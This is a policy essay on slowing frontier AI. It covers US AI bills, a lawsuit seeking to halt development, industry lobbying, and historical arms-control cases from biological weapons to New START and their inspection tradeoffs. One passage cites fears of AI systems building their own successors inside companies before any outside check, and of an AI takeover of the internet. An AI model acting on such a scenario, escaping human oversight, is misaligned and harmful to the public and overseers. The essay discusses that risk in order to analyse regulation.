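Stronger state rules have failed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That fine is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's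 annual revenue, which might persuade a company to file a report but not to give up a lead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers.

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what happens if the regulator is slow. Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so the company has to wait. If the government must instead step in to block a model, the company can release it before the regulator acts. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also gives the regulator no binding standards to apply.

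A rule about release does little about models that companies use only internally. Amodei most fears AI systems that build their successors, and they can do this before any customer sees them. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to addressing this, because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the growth of capabilities. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared an AI takeover of the internet.

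None of the proposals would bind a company outside American jurisdiction, so a strict limit would still reduce American companies' lead over China.

### A lawsuit to halt development

With no such statute in force, some opponents of frontier AI have turned to the courts. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

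Executives' public statements therefore support two opposite lawsuits, one accusing their companies of slowing down together and the other of failing to stop. The Public Citizen case faces large obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have already lost money or property, but the harm they fear most is in the future. A judge may also think that legislators should decide the pace of a whole industry. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind all five companies at once without any agreement among them, but it would not bind competitors that the plaintiffs had not sued.

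### Who wants these laws

Some of the support comes from inside the companies. By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The petition is easier to support than an actual slowdown because it asked only for the ability to slow down.

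On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Local bans can make computing capacity slower and more expensive to build, but a company can look for another town. Opponents might also accept a data centre if its owner paid for its power, but that would not reduce the danger from the models trained there.

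Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had not decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But groups campaigning for AI safety did well, while the industry's groups did poorly. Strong legislation is now much more likely to pass, though it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

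AI companies and their executives have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's law in 2025 and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes state regulation of AI.

### Baptists and bootleggers

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, named the alliance between people who want a rule on principle and people who profit from it. His example was American laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons and made them respectable, while bootleggers gained because the legal shops were closed. Yandle, who had worked at the FTC, thought such pairs helped explain which regulations pass and what form they take.

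Anthropic's critics count it among the companies that support regulation because they profit from it. Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's fears were not great enough to make him delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026).

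The best test of whether a rule protects the leading companies is its effect on new competitors. New York's revenue threshold exempts nearly all start-ups, so its law does very little to protect the leaders. A cap on the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Approval before release is more likely to favour the leaders, because a large company can more easily pay for tests and lawyers and survive a long wait. An exemption without a regulator would favour them most, since companies already at the frontier could set the terms on which others reached it.

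The leading companies also disagree about regulation, which suggests that it doesn't obviously benefit them. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, since a rule could help one leader at the expense of the rest. But a company can profit from a law that the public needs, as DuPont hoped to with limits on CFCs. If Anthropic wants a speed limit for safety, it should support one that a regulator sets and enforces, without an antitrust exemption. Its lobbying on the SAFE AI draft in 2027 will be better evidence of its motives than Amodei's essays.

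## Weapons that militaries gave up, and what those cases had in common

Armies have given up some effective weapons, even though no legislature can pass a law that binds rival armies. Three studies compare these cases with the more numerous failures. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looked for the qualities that make a weapon easy or hard to restrict. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, listed eight traits of successful bans. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, built on both and asked whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it.

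### What makes a ban last

States want to limit a weapon when its military value is low compared with the horror it causes. Military value usually matters more than the horror. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but the states that have them will not give them up. Crootof finds that most failed bans covered extremely effective weapons that could do something no other weapon could. Incendiaries such as flamethrowers, for example, cause terrible burns, but Watts points out that they can reach soldiers in bunkers, which few other weapons can do. States have therefore only restricted their use near civilians.

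Horror at a weapon has more influence on whether militaries give it up when another weapon would do the same job. Watts finds that states readily ban weapons whose wounds army doctors can't treat, such as weapons that leave fragments invisible to X-rays. The choice of which weapons to ban isn't always logical. The taboo against poison is thousands of years old, yet Scharre and Lamberth see no clear reason why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war.

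Whether a limit lasts also depends on how clear it is. Schelling observed that "no gas" is simple, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Rivals must also be able to see whether others comply, though inspection can expose military secrets. A limit is easier to keep when few states need to agree to it.

The table gives rough ratings of six promises on these factors. It leaves out horror, because people found all of these weapons horrible, and the number of states, because every promise except the first needed most of the great powers.

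| Promise | Military value | Clarity of the line | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons (United States alone, 1969) | Low for a nuclear power | Clear, except for defensive research | Hard | Kept |
| No biological weapons (treaty, 1972) | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet ones | Clear, with the same exception | Very hard | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
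| No blinding lasers (1995) | Low, because other weapons did the same job | Clear but narrow | Easy once an army used them | Kept |
| No gas shells (1899) | Unknown | Left out gas from cylinders | Easy once an army used them | Broken in 1915 |
| No bombs from balloons (1899) | Low, then rising with aircraft | Clear | Easy | Lapsed before 1914 |
| No sinking of merchant ships without rescuing the crew (1930 and 1936) | High | Blurred once the ships carried guns | Fairly easy | Collapsed within weeks of war |

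The wartime promises failed even though everyone could see the violations.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for about 25 years. They came to public attention because of a chemical weapons accident in March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near a Utah site where the army had been testing nerve gas. Members of Congress began asking what else the army was working on. In the spring of 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested a review of chemical and biological weapons, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May.

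The case against biological weapons was largely military. The weather determines where a cloud of germs goes, and its victims fall ill only days later, so a commander could not rely on it to stop an attack. The United States also didn't need germs to deter a germ attack, because it could threaten nuclear retaliation. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, added that germ weapons were cheap, so American research might show poorer countries how to build a weapon that could threaten the United States.

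These arguments persuaded the Pentagon's civilian leaders more than its generals, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep the option. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed these stockpiles over the next three years. But the generals lost little, because the country kept its nuclear weapons, its research on defences against germs, and its chemical weapons, which Nixon promised not to use first. It also went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order.

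Crootof repeats the common explanation that the United States gave up biological weapons because it had found them to be of limited military use. But *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, reports that the programme had only just produced a working arsenal when Nixon ended it. Both accounts can be true, because the weapons worked but a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. A weapon's value depends on what else its owner has, so a poorer state might have reached the opposite conclusion.

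### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work with germs for protective and peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The treaty provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought a country that cheated would gain little.

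Scharre and Lamberth note that the Soviet Union was building its second generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the work continued into the 1990s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

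Some of those running the Soviet programme thought they were keeping up with the Americans. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured its supposed sites in December 1991. This is another case of the security dilemma, because a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons factory. Nixon's renunciation did little to reassure the officials whose behaviour he most needed to change.

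Even without Soviet cooperation, the renunciation ended the risk of an accident with the American arsenal, stopped weapons research that others might have copied, and made possible a treaty that most members appear to have kept. It did not secure Soviet restraint or even honest information about Soviet weapons. The United States could safely hold back alone because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A company has no such protection if holding back would put it behind in its only line of business.

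### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used one in battle. Watts writes that the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development at the time, and that observers believed most major powers had programmes too. Most of these lasers were apparently meant to disable sensors and gunsights. But a laser strong enough to damage a gunsight can also blind the soldier looking through it, and Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was already advertising a laser that could injure eyes.

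Sweden proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons during the talks that led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Other states rejected it. They disagreed about whether blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering, and they feared losing the lasers that measure distances and mark targets. From 1989 to 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross held a series of expert meetings. Researchers described how a laser can turn the water in the eye to steam, how sudden blindness would damage morale, and how much it would cost to support blinded veterans for life. The campaign group Human Rights Watch also pressed for a ban. The United States resisted until 1995, when the Defense Department changed its policy a few weeks before the treaty's members adopted the ban in October.

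Armed forces gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Watts points out that a blinding laser hits only what its operator can see, so it reaches few targets that a rifle can't. Armies could keep dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, and Crootof notes that American troops used them in Iraq in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It allows blinding as a side effect of a lawful use, including an attack on optical equipment. This wording made the ban easier to accept. It also helped the ban last, because it defines the banned weapons by their purpose and not by a level of power that engineers might soon have exceeded.

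By 2015, 104 states had joined the ban on blinding lasers, including many with strong armed forces. Scharre and Lamberth judge the ban a success, although many armies could build such a laser. In this case, the number of states able to build one mattered less than how little any of them would gain from it.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* recommended the 1995 ban on blinding lasers to diplomats as a model for prohibiting robots that choose their own targets. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the comparison overlooked crucial differences. Armies already use some autonomous weapons, for instance where a human would react too slowly, and have no good substitute for them. Human Rights Watch is right that states can ban a weapon before they deploy it, but Crootof better explains why they did so in 1995, since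 the ban left armies other ways to do the same job.

### Promises that failed in war

In 1899 an international peace conference at The Hague banned projectiles designed only to spread asphyxiating gas. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, objected that people had always called new weapons barbarous but eventually adopted them, and the United States did not sign.

By the spring of 1915 the First World War had reached a stalemate in the trenches. Germany had twice fired shells filled with irritants, without effect, and feared that France, which had tried tear gas grenades, would find something better first. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and released 170 tons of chlorine. The gas injured or killed about 6,000 French soldiers. When others protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine from cylinders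 a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells in open breach of the ban. Germany had evaded its promise in the hope that gas would end the stalemate, before anyone knew whether it could. Gas failed to end it, and Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths from gas at 90,000, less than 1 percent of the war's total.

In the Second World War the main powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it in battle. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned its use, though many states had declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used it first. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped less than experience did, because both sides now knew that gas would not decide a battle and would bring retaliation. Japan did use gas against China, which had none of its own. They cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900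 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did so in response. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

Crootof sees the ban on chemical weapons as evidence that states can give up effective weapons, whereas Watts thinks gas never offered much advantage. Gas achieves little against an army with masks and gas of its own, though it forces soldiers to fight in clumsy protective gear. But it is far more dangerous to people without masks, such as the civilians whom Syria's government attacked during its civil war. The ban has therefore worked best where gas was least useful.

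The 1899 conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons were then too hard to steer to be much use as bombers. When delegates met again in 1907, the Wright brothers had flown and airships were improving quickly. The delegates renewed the ban, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it, probably because it now meant giving up a real military advantage. Crootof suggests that more states might have ratified it if it had not also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", but this is doubtful because the 1899 ban had included much the same words. A German airship bombed Liège within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1914 and killed nine civilians.

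A separate rule of 1907 prohibited bombing undefended towns. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences. Poland could hardly retaliate. Germany and Britain were more careful with each other until 24 August 1940, when German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler began the Blitz, and neither side held back after that. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this collapse more to accident and anger than to military advantage. Because the rule allowed some bombing, it was hard to tell a mistake from a decision to escalate, whereas any use of gas would have been an obvious violation.

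Submarines presented a harder problem because the law of the sea required a warship to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so lost its main protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Britain made the rule even more dangerous to follow by arming its merchant ships and telling their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany alternated between restraint and attack until January 1917, when it began sinking ships around Britain without warning in another attempt to break the stalemate. The United States entered the war three months later.

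Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, but France and others refused. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 instead applied to submarines the old rule that a warship generally had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, although the First World War had shown that submarines could hardly obey it. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to comply. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany had allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

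Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on submarines or military aircraft might have lasted, because a military can more easily refrain from using a weapon it does not have. But states rejected proposals to ban submarines in 1899 and again after the First World War, so a complete ban was not a practical option. States with small navies saw submarines as a defence they could afford.

### How far these cases can be trusted

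Some technologies also disappeared without a treaty. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, gives examples including nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing down AI has a broader list that includes human cloning and genetic engineering.

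Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. Many people remember the gas attacks at Ypres, while abandoned projects receive little attention or leave no public record. In hindsight, people also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Secrecy can also make restraint look more successful than it is. In 1978 a historian would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union had been violating it from the start. Some promises that look successful today may also have been secretly broken. Lists like Maas's and Grace's cannot show how common restraint is, because they leave out the many dangerous technologies that somebody built.

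The three studies of weapons bans have a related weakness. They draw their factors from the same history that they use to illustrate those factors. With eight traits and only a few dozen attempts, some combination will fit almost any outcome. Military value is especially easy to misjudge afterwards, because the German commanders at Ypres did not know that gas would fail to win the First World War. If a weapon's disappearance counts as evidence that it was useless, no case could disprove the theory. A fairer test would use only what officers believed before the decision.

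Some of Maas's examples are not cases of restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. English builders avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Teller's bomb is harder to classify, since it is difficult to name a target that would have needed it. Grace noted that some of the weapons on her own list might likewise not be useful.

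According to Scharre and Lamberth, Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, controlled the gunsmiths but never formally outlawed guns. They kept production to a few hundred small guns every other year, in a country with about half a million samurai. Maas lists this case as a 250-year ban on firearms. Japan had no serious foreign enemy until American warships arrived in 1853, and it then rearmed quickly. In England, which did face such enemies, Henry VIII limited guns to the rich in 1523 and lifted the restriction twenty years later, when he went to war with France.

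Restraint is easiest to recognise when a state gives up a working weapon it could afford to keep and overrules officers who want it. Nixon's decision is a good example, while the laser ban is a weaker one because most of the laser programmes had another purpose and could continue.

Maas doesn't expect AI to be an easy case. The technologies that states abandoned on their own often took years to develop, with no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution often controlled them. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improvement as they make it. Scharre and Lamberth add that a promise of "no AI" would be as vague as a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". They think states could still ban particular military uses of AI if those states can agree on exactly what is banned and find a way to check compliance.

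## Limits between armed rivals that inspect each other

An inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping a promise to limit its arms also sees the weaknesses of its bases and factories. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason states so often refuse inspectors and seldom agree to limit their arms. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race.

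### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. An agreement needs enough transparency that the first state would rather comply than risk being caught cheating. It also needs enough security that the inspectors don't learn so much that the second state would rather break the agreement and use what they learned in a war or an arms race.

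Some invented numbers show how these requirements can conflict. Suppose the first state gains 40 if it cheats undetected and loses 60 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, its average gain from cheating is 40(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, so it has no incentive to cheat once *p* reaches 40 percent. The second state gains 30 from the agreement and will keep it as long as the secrets its inspectors learn are worth no more than 30. Its spies and satellites already detect some cheating without permission, so only the additional detection from inspectors puts more secrets at risk.

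| Chance of detection without inspectors | Value of secrets revealed per percentage point that inspectors add | Highest safe chance of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Irrelevant | No inspectors needed | Agreement without inspection |
| 10% | 0.5 | 70% | Agreement with inspection |
| 10% | 2 | 25% | No agreement |
| 30% | 2 | 45% | Agreement with limited inspection |

In the third row, no level of inspection works, because detection must be at least 40 percent to prevent cheating but at most 25 percent to be safe. In the fourth, better satellites make the agreement workable by leaving less for the inspectors to do, even though the satellites are not good enough by themselves.

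A greater temptation to cheat raises the lower threshold. If undetected cheating brought 240 instead of 40, the chance of detection would have to reach 80 percent, and the agreement in the second row would fail too. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country skilled in nuclear technology, which would be more tempted to cheat. A complete ban needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred bombs, because a few hidden bombs matter more when there are supposed to be none. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always agree, however strong the temptation.

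Coe and Vaynman's most surprising case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have shown how to reach him. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspectors' request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had the weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

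The recordings are strong evidence because they show what Saddam's circle said in private. But Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep inspectors away. Coe and Vaynman also tested their argument on the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with the Iraqi case, these races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Nobody knows how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

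A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the problem in theory, but the CIA infiltrated the UN teams that inspected Iraq.

### Battleships that anyone could count

Battleships belong in the first row of the table because navies could count each other's without inspectors. After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued their large wartime building programmes, and Britain felt forced to match them, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. On 6 February 1922, these three countries, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty's text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), names every capital ship that each country could keep. The treaty set ceilings for the United States, Britain and Japan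 in the ratio 5:5:3.

| Country | Ceiling in tons | Capital ships kept at first | Ships scrapped or cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 30 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 22 | 23 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 17 |
| France | 175,000 | 10 | None required at once |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10 | None required at once |

The three largest navies had six months to make the condemned ships unfit to fight, and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one "from one source or another". A navy could not hide a whole battleship, though it could hide some extra tonnage, as Japan and Italy later did with their cruisers.

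The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft, which were harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspection would have convinced governments that their rivals were complying. Britain refused such inspection because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend the French. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

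Competition moved to ships whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit, such as cruisers. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, as the history blog Naval Gazing (2018) recounts. The negotiators therefore limited only the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons, and its guns, to 8 inches. Navies soon built cruisers up to those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the number of cruisers, which stayed unlimited until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

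Navies also had plenty of unused allowance for aircraft carriers, and the treaty let them convert some battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history published by the US Navy, Somogyi and Blanton (2022) suggest that these rules helped carriers become so important. Two of Japan's converted ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

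### Money or trust

Somogyi and Blanton consider money the main motive for the Washington treaty. France and Italy had war damage to repair, and American voters in a recession wanted lower military spending. According to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, an overwhelming vote in Congress for a conference forced President Harding to call one. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control generally confirms what governments have already decided at home. Since 1919, for example, Britain had told its armed forces to plan their budgets as if no great war would come for ten years.

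Costlow's argument explains why governments wanted to build fewer ships, but not why they thought it was safe. Even a government eager to save money would have hesitated to scrap its battleships while its rivals finished theirs. The treaty let them all save money at the same time, and the ships were large enough for each government to see whether the others had complied. Trust contributed little. American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates during the conference, so the Americans knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

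Japan disliked the ratio, but in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it hard for either to fight near Japan. The National Interest notes that the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases anyway. He therefore gave up bases that the United States would probably not have built.

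The bargain failed once Japan's leaders valued expansion more than savings. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, which ended the treaty for all members at the end of 1936. American and British leaders were confident they could outbuild Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the *Los Angeles Times*: "So now for a naval race!" The treaty had saved its members money for more than a decade, but it had not resolved the conflict between Japanese and American aims in Asia.

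### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control atomic energy from the uranium mine onwards. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. An earlier version of the plan called for the authority to own the most dangerous plants, because the experts who drafted it doubted that inspectors alone could police national ones.

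The United States would give up its bombs last. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb, the country would reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after the matching controls were in place.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet reply, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He wanted the steps in the opposite order. His draft convention, described in nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), would have banned atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, and required states to destroy them within three months.

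Both governments had reason to fear moving first. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had to trust the promise of a closed country that might be building its own and would have a monopoly if it succeeded. If the Soviet Union had let in the international authority first, it would have shown foreigners where its mines and laboratories were and given up its bomb project, while the Americans kept their bombs and could have halted the process at any stage. Even if the Americans had destroyed every bomb, they would still have known how to make more.

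Jervis's advice to break one large exchange into many small ones was hard to follow here. Destroying three of the nine American bombs would have left the monopoly intact, and the advantage would have disappeared all at once when the last bomb was destroyed.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection. In late July, Gromyko told a UN committee that its importance was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. That position left the Americans no way to meet the lower threshold in Coe and Vaynman's model. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on Baruch's plan in late December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

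The United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed a timetable under which the other would take the early risks. A better timetable would probably not have been enough to secure an agreement, because in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and he had little reason to stop before it succeeded. The two countries first limited their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when each had something comparable to give up.

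### Missile limits that satellites could check

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American factories. But President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed similar limits in May 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to spy satellites, which had become good enough to replace inspectors.

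The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (underground silos and submarine tubes). It covered launchers because satellites could count them reliably but could not count the missiles. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers and defence sites from them.

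The armed forces on both sides could accept these terms because they kept most of what they wanted. A missile defence was expensive, and the other side could overwhelm it by adding warheads. The Soviet Union feared America's lead in missile defence, while the Nixon administration doubted that Congress would keep paying for an American system. The launcher freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers but let the United States put several warheads on each missile, a technology in which it was ahead. The American chiefs of staff supported the agreements after the administration backed new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber.

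Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the ABM Treaty as serving disarmament, stability and advantage at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, writes that both superpowers feared challenges to their joint dominance might lead to war, and used arms control to contain them. These shared interests could support an agreement without much trust. But competition shifted to weapons the limits did not cover, as it had with cruisers in the 1920s, and both sides kept adding warheads to their missiles. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

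### The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles

The Soviet SS-20 was harder to limit because its mobile launcher could move at night, so satellites might miss it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then began to worry that Soviet inspectors could also enter American plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. They called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would even have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

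Negotiators solved much of the problem by inspecting less. The factory that made the SS-20 also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty would allow. The missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate to measure a missile's second stage through its container. The scanner showed whether the missile was an SS-20 but revealed little about the SS-25. Each extra point of detection would therefore expose far less valuable secrets, which is the change from the third row of the table to the second.

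Soviet politicians also overruled their generals. In August 1986 Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the general staff, objected to inspections of troops in Europe because they would show how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. The politicians decided that inspection would embarrass the armed forces more than it would endanger the country.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 and the United States 846. In exchange for the larger cut, the Soviet Union got rid of American missiles in West Germany that could strike its territory within minutes. Both countries kept long-range missiles able to hit many of the same targets. A complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because finding a single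 banned missile would prove a violation.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russia put its missile on display, but American officials said they could not determine its range by looking at it. The United States also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, which made up most of the Chinese missile arsenal. It left the treaty in August 2019. Russia then promised not to be the first to deploy missiles the treaty had banned, and dropped the promise in August 2025.

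### How New START came apart

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each side's long-range nuclear forces to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The agreement lost its parts one at a time:

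| Date | What ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Inspections | The Covid-19 pandemic |
| 2023 | Exchange of data, and any prospect of new inspections | Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine, and the United States responded in kind |
| February 2026 | The legal limits | The treaty expired without a replacement |

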